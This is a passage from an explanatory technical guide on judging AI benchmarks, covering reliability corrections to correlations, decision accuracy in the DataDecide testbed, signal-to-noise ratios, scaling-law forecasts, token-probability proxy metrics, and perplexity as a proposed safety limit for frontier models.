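The errors are mean squared errors. Correction clearly helps with 500 units. With 100 or fewer, the cautious rule does no better than no correction, and Spearman's formula does far worse. The rule also helps little when the true correlation is high. With a true correlation of 0.8 and 50 units, its error was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for no correction and 0.29 for a method that chose a minimum reliability by simulation.

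Reliabilities of 0.2 are much lower than the planners' 0.64 and 0.70, so the table is too pessimistic for them in one respect. Even with reliabilities of 0.5 and 50 units, though, the cautious rule reduced the error only from 0.060 to 0.055. The planners have only fifteen units, fewer than in any of these simulations. If they measured each model twice, an estimated reliability would have to exceed about 0.50 to pass the test. The criterion's reliability of 0.70 would pass, but its upper bound would be about 0.85. A one-sided version of the rule would therefore raise the correlation from 0.60 to 0.65 instead of 0.72.

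### The wrong reliability

A reliability has to describe the same scores as the correlation it corrects. If the planners rerun the same projects with the same models and get a reliability of 0.95, that figure leaves out chance differences in which projects the trial included. To predict success on new projects, they need the lower figure of 0.70. Dividing by √0.95 instead undercorrects the correlation, giving 0.62.

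The correlation and the reliabilities also have to come from the same set of models. If the correlation across all models, old and new, were 0.90, correcting it with the frontier models' reliabilities would give 1.34, above the maximum possible correlation of 1. Range restriction is a separate problem with its own correction. Li and Ni note that the number of runs matters too. An analyst who correlates five-run averages should use the reliability of a five-run average, because the single-run reliability is lower and would correct too much.

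Cronbach's alpha can cause the same mistake when it underestimates reliability. Moss cites a simulation in which a true reliability of 0.70 produced an alpha in the mid-0.50s. Using 0.55 instead of 0.70 would raise the planners' one-sided figure from 0.72 to 0.81. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) had this problem when it repeated a comparison of human and model questionnaire data using 16 short subscales instead of seven full scales. The subscales' alphas were too low, so the correction inflated the human correlations and changed the comparison with the models.

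The formula is exact only for Pearson correlations. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied it to rank correlations in a study of language models as judges, and describes the result as approximate. For code review, the corrected correlation was 0.62, above the range of 0.37 to 0.51 that the researchers had predicted before the analysis. The relationship may be stronger than they expected, but reliabilities set too low would also inflate the corrected value.

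### Errors that both tests share

The derivation dropped the covariance between the two errors. If the same language model grades the benchmark and the projects, and happens to be generous to the same models both times, that covariance is positive. With a correlation of c between the errors, the two-sided correction gives

true correlation + c × √((1 − ρX)(1 − ρY) / (ρX ρY))

where ρX and ρY are the two reliabilities. In the planners' case, a c of 0.3 raises the observed correlation from 0.60 to 0.70. The two-sided correction then gives 1.05, even with unlimited data, and the one-sided correction gives 0.84 instead of 0.72. Dividing by a reliability rescales the inflated correlation but cannot subtract the part that the shared error added.

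An error correlation of 0.3 is plausible, since Li and Ni measured one of 0.28 between their two difficulty scores when both came from the same training run. They avoided this shared error by taking the two scores from different runs, which gave a raw correlation of 0.64 and a corrected one of 0.88. When both scores came from the same runs, the corrected correlation was 0.94. The true value for these images is unknown, so the comparison can't show which corrected figure is closer, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from shared error.

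Benchmarks may share errors in less obvious ways. The factor analysis in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggested that scores on WinoGrande and ARC, a set of school science questions, vary together more than one general ability would explain. The cause could be a similar answer format or a real skill that both tests need, and the analysis does not distinguish between the two.

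Leaked answers are harder to correct for than an inconsistent grader, because an advantage from memorisation counts as true score and leaves the reliabilities high. The corrected correlation may then accurately estimate how two contaminated tests relate but be no use for predicting performance on work that hasn't leaked. The planners' private projects reduce this risk, and having engineers review the results avoids a shared grader.

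### What to report

An analyst who corrects a validity coefficient should report the raw value, both reliabilities and how they were estimated, the corrected value, and an interval for it. In published corrections, the interval is the part most often too optimistic, because the usual method treats the reliabilities as known. In Moss's simulations, with samples of 50 to 400, that method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time on average, and coverage was worst in the small samples. Moss's own method allows for uncertainty in the reliabilities, and its intervals are usually wider than necessary. For a raw correlation of 0.20 with reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, each estimated from 100 people, it gives an interval of −0.16 to 0.996.

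Readers can check whether a corrected interval includes this extra uncertainty. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) used simulated data with a true regression slope of 1.0. The raw interval for the slope was 0.788 to 0.955, and the corrected interval, 0.915 to 1.109, contained the true value. The paper states that the corrected interval reflects the uncertainty in the reliability of 0.861, but its ends equal the raw ends divided by 0.861, as they would if the reliability were treated as exact.

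For the planners' fifteen models, the 95% interval around the raw 0.60 is 0.13 to 0.85. Treating the criterion's reliability as known stretches it to roughly 0.15 to 1. The reliability is uncertain too, with a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.88 even if the planners know the size of the trial error exactly. Combining the worst ends of two 97.5% intervals, one for the raw correlation and one for the reliability, gives 0.05 to 1. Their report could read:

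| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation, fifteen models | 0.60 | 0.13 to 0.85 |
| Benchmark reliability | 0.64 | 0.34 to 0.86 |
| Criterion reliability | 0.70 | 0.44 to 0.88 |
| Correlation corrected for the criterion only | 0.72 | 0.05 to 1 |

If there were more models, a better way to get the last interval would be to resample the models, or whole families of them, and recalculate everything each time. A correction also can't rule out chance when the uncorrected interval includes zero, because dividing both ends by the same positive number leaves zero inside.

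A rough lower bound on the reliability is sometimes enough. *Breakdown Reliability for Saturated Fixed-Effect Inference* (2026) makes this point about regression, where a correction requires an estimate of the reliability but a robustness check requires only a lower bound. If the planners are confident that the criterion's reliability is at least 0.5, a one-sided correction can raise a raw correlation of 0.60 to at most 0.85. They could then rule out that noise in the trials alone had lowered a correlation of 0.90 to 0.60, but a different set of fifteen models might still have given a higher raw correlation. To reduce that uncertainty they would need more models, because running more projects per model would do little.

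## Selecting benchmarks whose small-model results carry over to large models

Suppose the planners' laboratory uses small models' benchmark scores to choose among 25 sets of training data for its one large training run. A wrong choice is expensive, and the laboratory will probably never discover it, because it won't train large models on the sets it rejected. Some benchmarks are much better than others for making this choice.

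### Decision accuracy

Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of options that come out in the same order with small models as with large ones. Comparing 25 recipes involves 300 pairs, so a decision accuracy of 80% means that 240 pairs are in the right order, compared with about 150 from guessing.

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If there are no ties,

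tau = 2 × decision accuracy − 1

so a decision accuracy of 80% is a tau of 0.6. For normally distributed scores, it also corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.81, while 90% corresponds to about 0.95.

Decision accuracy counts every pair of recipes equally, so misranking two whose large models would score 50.1% and 50.2% lowers it as much as misranking two that would score 40% and 50%. A laboratory that cares about the size of its mistakes should also estimate how far its chosen recipe falls short of the best one.

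### The DataDecide testbed

Measuring decision accuracy requires training the large models that a laboratory would normally skip. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this at a modest scale in *DataDecide*, training models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The corpora included well-known web collections and variants, such as ones with the code removed or with stricter quality filters. They trained each combination of corpus and size with three random seeds, which set the model's starting weights and the order of its data, for a total of 1,050 models.

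The criterion was the average accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models on OLMES, a suite of ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Averaging over the three seeds matters because, for some recipes, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was up to 2 points on most benchmarks.

Ranking the recipes with 150-million-parameter models ordered about 80% of pairs correctly. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so each small run took about 2% of the compute needed for a large one. The share of pairs ordered correctly, called decision accuracy, rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute used. Partly trained models ranked the recipes as well as smaller, fully trained models that used the same amount of compute.

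The results differed greatly between benchmarks. ARC Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions, gave useful rankings with about 100,000 times less compute than the target models needed. Rankings from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were little better than guessing until they came from partly trained versions of the target models. Rankings from HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, were uninformative up to a certain amount of compute, then improved steadily.

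Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws, which extend a curve through the scores of several small models to predict the score of a large one. None of them chose between recipes better than ranking the recipes at one model size with the same amount of computing. In principle, a curve can show that a recipe that does worse in small models will overtake the others in larger ones. The recipes' curves seemed to cross often, although noise made real crossings hard to identify. Extending a curve magnifies small errors in it, which may have cancelled out the advantage.

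### Signal and noise

Few laboratories could repeat this experiment for every new benchmark. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheaper way to tell which benchmarks to trust, using 30 benchmarks and several hundred models. They define signal across a group of models trained with similar amounts of computing:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

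Noise describes how much a single model's score varies over its last few checkpoints:

noise = standard deviation of the checkpoint scores / average checkpoint score

Suppose 25 small models have scores ranging from 30% to 42%, with an average of 36%, and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 1 point over its last five checkpoints. The signal is 12/36, or 0.33, and the noise is 1/36, or 0.028, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 12.

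Checkpoints are convenient because a training run produces them anyway. To see whether the noise between checkpoints tracks other kinds of noise, the team trained another 20 models, changing the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variance in noise from starting weights and 86% of the variance in noise from data order. Checkpoints are therefore a good guide to which benchmarks are noisiest, but the correlation doesn't show that the different kinds of noise are equally large.

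Across the OLMES benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a 0.791 correlation with decision accuracy when models of 60 to 750 million parameters were used to predict the ranking of models at 1 billion. Signal alone and noise alone correlated only weakly with decision accuracy, as expected, because reliability depends on both the spread of the scores and the size of the errors. But OLMES has only ten benchmarks. If they are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.32 to 0.95.

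*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) reports similar correlations, of 0.81 to 0.85, across five strategic games. Five data points add little evidence, and the smaller-scale experiment used fewer repeated games rather than a smaller model.

The results for individual benchmarks show both the general pattern and some large exceptions. In this table, Heineman and colleagues measured the ratio on models with 1 billion parameters, and decision accuracy is for 150-million-parameter models predicting the ranking at 1 billion:

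| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 27.9 | 68% |
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 93% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 83% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 55% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 51% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 46% |

TriviaQA has the highest ratio but mediocre decision accuracy. Models have to write their own answers to its questions, and the 150-million-parameter models may have answered too few correctly to give a useful ranking. A laboratory should therefore calculate the ratio at the size of its small models as well as at larger sizes.

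### How the ratio relates to reliability

If signal were the standard deviation of the models' true scores, and noise the standard deviation of their errors, a ratio of s would give

reliability = s² / (s² + 1)

A ratio of 2 would then mean a reliability of 0.8. Heineman and colleagues use the range of the models' scores instead of their standard deviation, and the range tends to grow as more models are added. For normally distributed scores, it averages about 3.9 standard deviations for 25 models and 2.8 for eight. With 25 models, a ratio based on the range therefore has to be about 8 to match a ratio of 2 based on the standard deviation.

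The range of observed scores also includes noise. Twenty-five equally good models would still spread over about 3.9 standard deviations of noise, so a ratio of 4 may not reflect any real differences. Allowing for this gives a rough conversion for 25 models:

reliability = 1 − (3.9 / ratio)²

The formula gives about 0.84 for MMLU and 0.50 for SocialIQA. For MATH and GSM8K, the ratio is so low that the result is negative, which we can read as zero. These estimates cover only noise from training. They leave out noise from the choice of questions, which doesn't lower decision accuracy much because the small and large models answer the same questions.

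The range has little advantage over the standard deviation as a measure of signal. Heineman and colleagues compared about twenty such measures and found that the ratio based on the range accounted for 56.9% of the variance in decision accuracy, while the one based on the standard deviation accounted for 56.6%. The standard deviation is probably the better choice for most laboratories because it is easier to compare between groups of different sizes and depends less on one unusually good or bad model.

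### Three ways to improve a benchmark

A laboratory can remove the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and found that using only the best 16 raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over the full test. For AutoBencher, a set of questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, using the best six subtasks raised it by 5 points. Some subtasks will have a high ratio by luck, so the laboratory should check the result on recipes it didn't use in the selection. It should also check that the remaining subtasks still cover the abilities it wants to measure.

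A low ratio might also point to faulty questions. Of 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions had errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But if the comparison covered all 57 subjects, we would expect about seven by chance, so the evidence is fairly weak.

A random sample of 1,000 ARC Easy questions gave higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU, which has more than ten times as many questions. For some benchmarks, adding questions beyond about 1,000 improved decision accuracy only slightly.

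Averaging a model's scores over its last few checkpoints requires no extra training. When Heineman and colleagues did this for both the small and large models, decision accuracy for the combined score on all 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. For most individual benchmarks, decision accuracy changed by about a point or less, and for a few it fell slightly.

The remaining option is to replace accuracy with a score based on the probability a model gives to the correct answer. This score can reveal differences between models before any of them can answer the questions.

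*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers of an open model applied these ideas. They used more examples from noisy tasks and dropped the noisiest tasks. They also removed a benchmark from the overall average if its noise would have dominated the result.

### Predicting the score itself

Some decisions need a number as well as a ranking. A laboratory may want to know whether a large model will be good enough to justify its cost. Scaling-law prediction error measures how far off such a forecast is:

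error = |predicted score − actual score| / actual score

A forecast of 63% for a model that scores 60% has an error of 5%.

Heineman and colleagues made these forecasts in two steps. One curve predicts a model's loss on the correct answers from its size and amount of training data. (Loss is low when a model assigns high probability to the text.) An S-shaped curve then converts loss into a benchmark score. They used much smaller models to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 benchmarks. The prediction errors had a correlation of 0.653 with the large model's noise over its last 30 checkpoints.

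Noise in the large model's score should increase the prediction error, because no curve can predict a random fluctuation. But part of the correlation between noise and error may arise because both are divided by the large model's score, so a one-point error and a one-point fluctuation both look large on a benchmark where the model scores 10%. With only one large model, a small error can also be luck. The errors for MMLU, TriviaQA, SocialIQA and the programming test MBPP+ were all around 2–3%, but their noise differed. Heineman and colleagues recommend relying on benchmarks where both the error and the noise are low.

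*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) gives a more pessimistic picture. It re-examines 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and tests whether performance on each one followed a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) did. Performance on the other 28 fell as models improved, rose and fell, was too noisy, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

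The 39% is the share of tasks with a close fit, and the study gives no numerical cut-off for what counts as close. Later papers cite this result as evidence that only a minority of scaling laws for tasks extrapolate reliably, but it doesn't measure how often forecasts of larger models succeed. That rate could be lower than 39%, because a curve can fit well and still extrapolate badly, or higher, if some of the irregular curves came from the way the experiments were done.

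Lourie and colleagues found several such causes. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on the RedPajama corpus looked better than models trained on the C4 corpus when the team measured loss on web text, but worse when it measured loss on computer code. Details of the test also mattered. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' data but improved smoothly in the DataDecide data, where the test had a different number of answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in the DataDecide models because their losses were all similar, the same problem that range restriction causes for correlations.

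The study draws on only two research projects, and Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may overcome the difficulties. Some later results support this view. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from the training budget, for models of up to 17 billion parameters with a fixed ratio of data to model size. This extrapolated better than the two-step method, in which errors in the first step carry over into the second. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict accuracy on 66 tasks, with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves.

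An error of 2 points is large when two recipes differ by half a point, but it does less harm if it is the same for every recipe. Forecasts that are all 5 points too high still put the recipes in the right order. This helps explain how DataDecide found useful rankings on tasks with irregular scaling curves. A laboratory should therefore judge its method by decision accuracy when choosing between recipes, and by prediction error when a decision depends on the score itself.

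### Recipes that need different settings

DataDecide used the same training settings for every recipe at a given model size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that laboratories instead tune the settings of a large run to suit its data. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, mattered most. In one comparison, a 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on a web corpus than on a version with more of the repeated text removed, but a slightly higher learning rate reversed the order.

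Wang and colleagues tested 23 recipes and tuned larger models, with up to 1 billion parameters, separately for each recipe. When they trained the small models at standard learning rates, the ranking of recipes by small-model performance had a rank correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from the tuned larger models. At much lower learning rates, the correlation was above 0.92. If scores are normally distributed, these correlations correspond to decision accuracies of about 78% and 88%.

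Their explanation is that, with very small steps, the results depend mainly on how similar the training data is to the test text, and ranking the recipes by this similarity gives much the same order at every model size. Larger steps add effects that depend on the combination of data and settings. The low learning rate makes the small models worse, but that doesn't matter if the laboratory needs only the ranking.

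Poor tuning can also hide a scaling law. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random hyperparameter settings on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They could see no scaling law with four settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Running that many small models takes relatively little compute. If data grows in proportion to model size, a single run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

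That study recommends small experiments for comparing model designs trained on the same data. If the data changes, two models with the same loss may have different abilities, so the researchers think small experiments have limited power to predict large-scale results. The DataDecide rankings suggest this view is a little too pessimistic for choosing between corpora, at least up to 1 billion parameters.

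### Tasks on which small models only guess

A model that guesses on four-option questions will score about 25%. On 500 questions, that score has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the best and worst of 25 guessing models would typically differ by 7 or 8 points, and their ranking would have nothing to do with their training data. In the table above, decision accuracy for MATH and GSM8K is about what guessing would give, because the small models could solve almost none of the problems.

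Sometimes a benchmark's format makes it uninformative for small models, which often can't choose a letter from a list even when they have some idea of the answer. In the cloze format, the evaluator checks which possible answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it the list. DataDecide used this format throughout. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) found it the most informative format for models early in training, and multiple choice the least informative. But a laboratory that will judge its large model on multiple-choice questions needs to know how well cloze scores from small models predict multiple-choice scores from large ones, which can't be inferred from high decision accuracy with the cloze format at both sizes.

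If changing the format or the metric doesn't help, the laboratory can use easier questions on the same subject or train somewhat larger test models. But easier questions may rank the recipes differently, and training larger models leaves less money for comparing recipes.

### From 32 billion parameters to the frontier

The best benchmark for comparing models changes as they grow. Heineman and colleagues calculated signal-to-noise ratios at four larger sizes:

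| Benchmark | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| SocialIQA | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.3 | 17.4 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| MATH | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |

HellaSwag and SocialIQA become less useful as models approach the highest achievable scores, while MATH becomes useful once models can solve some of its problems. Frontier models now far surpass the 32-billion-parameter models in the table, so even its last column is a poor guide to which benchmarks can distinguish between them.

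The table also shows only how well each benchmark separates finished models. To measure the signal, Heineman and colleagues had to use open models from different developers, with at least eight at each size, and these models differ in much more than their training data. They could not measure decision accuracy, because that would have required training many large models on competing recipes. The direct evidence on decision accuracy extends only to the largest DataDecide models, which took about 7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to train. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 1,700 times as many.

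All these results are for base models. Later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length, could change which recipe is best. Patel, Reddy and colleagues wrote in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) that they knew of no testbed like DataDecide for difficult reasoning tasks. Forecasters outside AI laboratories rarely see competing recipes trained under the same conditions, and usually have to rely on trends across developers and release dates.

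The planners also care more about success on long software projects than about any benchmark score. Suppose the small models' scores have a correlation of 0.81 with the large models' scores on the same benchmark, which corresponds to a decision accuracy of 80%. Suppose also that, across recipes, the large models' scores have a correlation of 0.72 with success on long projects. If the small models' scores predict project success only through their relationship with the large models' scores, their correlation with project success is 0.81 × 0.72, or 0.58. Ranking recipes by the small models' scores would then put only about 70% of pairs in the right order for project success. With that accuracy, the planners would do better to use the small models to narrow 25 recipes down to four or five, and then compare those at the largest size their budget allows.

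## Using loss and token probabilities instead of accuracy

The 150-million-parameter models in the DataDecide experiments solved almost no GSM8K problems, so their accuracy was useless for choosing between training recipes. But two models that both fail a problem can still assign different probabilities to the right answer. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An evaluator can therefore give it an existing text and record the probability it assigns to each token in that text.

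### Loss and perplexity

Suppose a text continues with two tokens, and a model gave the first a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 0.125. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which comes to 0.69 for the first token and 2.08 for the second. Cross-entropy loss is the average:

loss = (0.69 + 2.08) / 2 = 1.39

Perplexity puts the same information on another scale:

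perplexity = e^loss = e^1.39 = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Some developers report log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss.

Loss per token and perplexity both depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A second model might treat the same text as a single token and give it a probability of 0.5 × 0.125, or 0.0625. Its loss per token is 2.77 and its perplexity is 16, although both models found the text equally probable. To compare models with different tokenizers, an analyst has to divide the total loss by a quantity that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters.

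### Why accuracy can jump while loss falls smoothly

Imagine a problem whose answer is ten tokens long, with no credit unless all ten are right. If the model has the same chance of getting each token right, and the chances are independent, its score depends on that chance as follows:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
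| 0.70 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

On a test of 100 such problems, a model in the first row would almost certainly score zero, and so would a much worse one. Their losses would differ clearly, so switching to loss can raise a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio for small models. Multiple-choice tests have a similar threshold. If a wrong option has a probability of 0.30, a model gets no credit as the right option's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25.

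In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo applied this reasoning to "emergent" abilities, which seemed to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly in large ones. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, improvement with size looked gradual. Larger tests also showed that the smaller models did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both of which give all-or-nothing credit.

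Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks, models performed at chance until their loss on general text fell below a threshold, even when performance was measured with continuous metrics. A metric can also improve smoothly without predicting accuracy. The right option's probability may rise from 0.20 to 0.30 while a wrong option's rises from 0.25 to 0.35, so the loss on the right answer improves but the model still chooses the wrong one. Lourie and colleagues found that the relationship between loss and task performance was often irregular. A forecaster who knows the next model's loss quite precisely still has to convert it into task performance, and most of the difficulty is in that conversion.

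### Token statistics on expert solutions

General web text contains few of the steps that matter for solving a hard mathematics or programming problem. Patel and colleagues therefore measured how well a model predicts an expert's solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to each crucial step when given the problem and the solution up to that point.

They start with a set of problems and written solutions. In the main experiment three strong open models wrote the solutions, and the team kept the wrong ones, since real experts make mistakes too. The candidate model reads each solution once without writing anything. At each of the last 1,000 tokens, the method records ten statistics, such as the loss, the rank of the expert's token among the model's guesses, and whether that token was among the model's top one, two, three or five. It then averages each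 statistic in eight ways, which give more weight to different kinds of token:

proxy = sum of (statistic × weight) / sum of weights

Suppose the model's first guess matches the expert on a common token and misses on a rare one. Its unweighted average accuracy is 0.5. Weighting the common token by 0.1 and the rare one by 0.9 lowers it to 0.1. Combining ten statistics with eight weightings gives 80 proxy metrics.

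The team tested these on 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, from six families, and six difficult benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They chose a proxy using four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, and repeated this for all 15 ways of holding out two. The average rank correlations with accuracy on the held-out benchmarks were:

| Predictor | Rank correlation |
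|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Best single proxy | 0.54 |
| Best combination of three proxies | 0.78 |
| Learned combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

rBridge, a method by Koh and colleagues, also measures loss on expert solutions, but weights each token by the probability that the expert model gave it. It did no better than ordinary loss here, so using expert solutions isn't enough on its own. The choice of statistics seems to matter a great deal. The single proxy selected most often was the share of the expert's tokens that matched the model's first guess, with extra weight on rare tokens.

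The 0.81 is probably somewhat optimistic. In each round the team chose the proxies using a random 60% of the models, about 11 of the 18, but tested them on all 18. Although the benchmarks were new to the method, most of the models had already been used to choose the proxies, and the rest may have been closely related to those. The published spread of 0.04 measures only how much the result depends on which models were sampled. A single rank correlation of 0.81 across 18 models would have a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.94. For loss, at 0.36, the interval would be about −0.14 to 0.72. Averaging over six benchmarks narrows both intervals a little, but 18 models are still few for learning 80 weights.

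The method appeals to the planners because it is cheap. Their company already has finished code from old projects, and a model could read it without an engineer reviewing anything. But Patel and colleagues did not test tasks that an agent carries out over many steps. A project can have many good solutions, so the method would underrate a model that prefers a different design from the engineer's, and it would overrate a model that was trained on the company's code. Few commercial developers let outsiders see the probabilities their models give to a supplied text, so the planners could use the method on their own models and on open ones, but probably not on a competitor's.

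### Choosing training data and forecasting from checkpoints

Patel and colleagues also tried the proxies on DataDecide's 25 corpora. DataDecide had already shown that scores based on the probability of the right answer could predict the ranking of the 1-billion-parameter models with 0.01% of those models' compute. The best of the new proxies measures how often the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses, with extra weight on common tokens. It ordered more than 85% of pairs of corpora correctly with about 0.001% of the 1-billion-parameter models' compute. Ranking the corpora equally well by benchmark accuracy required roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the proxy did.

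The team picked this proxy after seeing the results for all 80, so luck could explain some of its success, but not much. If 80 proxies were useless and independent, the best of them would reach a decision accuracy of about 67% on 25 corpora by chance. These proxies resemble each other, which lowers that figure. A more serious limit is that the proxies were judged against the average score on OLMES, whose questions are fairly easy. Nobody has shown that the same proxies would choose the right corpus for difficult reasoning or long software projects.

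The third experiment followed the open model OLMo-3-7B through a single training run. The team fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps, then predicted the model's scores on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. The average error was 2.4 percentage points with the proxies, 5.9 with loss on web text, and 5.5 with the number of training steps. On HellaSwag, all the curves fitted the early checkpoints well, but the forecast from loss was off by 9.4 points, compared with 0.3 for the forecast from the proxy.

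Results on individual benchmarks varied a lot around these averages. The proxy forecast was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. On ARC Easy it missed by 4.9 points, while the forecast from loss missed by 0.1. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, it missed by 6.9, while the forecast from the number of steps was almost exact. Patel and colleagues describe the proxy as comparable on the benchmarks where it lost, which is hard to accept for those two. Each figure is also the error of a single forecast about one model, so the ranking of the methods could well change with another run.

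### Why loss works better within one recipe

Loss has predicted benchmark scores much more reliably when the models share the same data, tokenizer and later training, and differ only in size or length of training. A bigger model predicts nearly every kind of text better, so its loss is lower and its benchmark scores are higher. A laboratory can plot scores against loss to forecast how a model will perform.

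Models trained with different recipes can have the same average loss but different abilities. On a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem, a model can lower its average loss by 0.02 by predicting every token slightly better, or by cutting the loss on ten crucial tokens from 3 to 1 and leaving the other 990 unchanged. The second change is likely to help the model solve more problems, but both changes produce the same average loss.

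Loss is also lower when a model is suitably unsure, which accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose two models predict ten yes-or-no answers. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 nine times and 0.001 once, so it is right 90% of the time, with an average loss of 0.70. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 six times and 0.4 four times, so it is right only 60% of the time, but its average loss is lower, at 0.67. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero et al., 2026) uses a mathematical proof about Transformers, the design behind most language models, to make a more general case, and concludes that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models.

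The largest difference between recipes may come after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. The usual loss figure describes the model before this stage. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, lists pretraining losses for OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index:

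| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Lower loss is better, so a useful loss figure should have a strong negative correlation with the index. The correlation is about 0.08 across the first four models, but adding GPT-6.2 Astra changes it to −0.88, almost entirely because that model is far from the others on both measures. Loss separates models that are years apart but doesn't correctly rank the four that are close together. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

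Loss can predict index scores much better when the models being compared differ less. The article gives the loss and index score of seven recent Anthropic models, four released and three internal, from June to November 2026, and the correlation between the two is −0.95. These models probably share much of their data and later training. However, part of the correlation is a shared time trend, because losses were falling and scores rising throughout those months. Among earlier Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, even though their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

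The 0.36 that Patel and colleagues found for loss should also be read with care, because they appear to have measured loss on finished reasoning models. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* used each model's loss before its later training, adjusted for tokenizers. That loss and release date together predicted the capability index of 19 open-weight reasoning models with an R² of 0.90. However, Ivanov calculated the R² on the same models used to fit the line, and release date accounts for part of it.

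### Perplexity as a limit on frontier models

In November 2026, pretraining loss became the subject of a policy dispute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone.

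*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's log-perplexity figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's best internal model in November was at 0.732. At the recent rate, falling from there to Pachocki's range would take roughly two and a half to four months.

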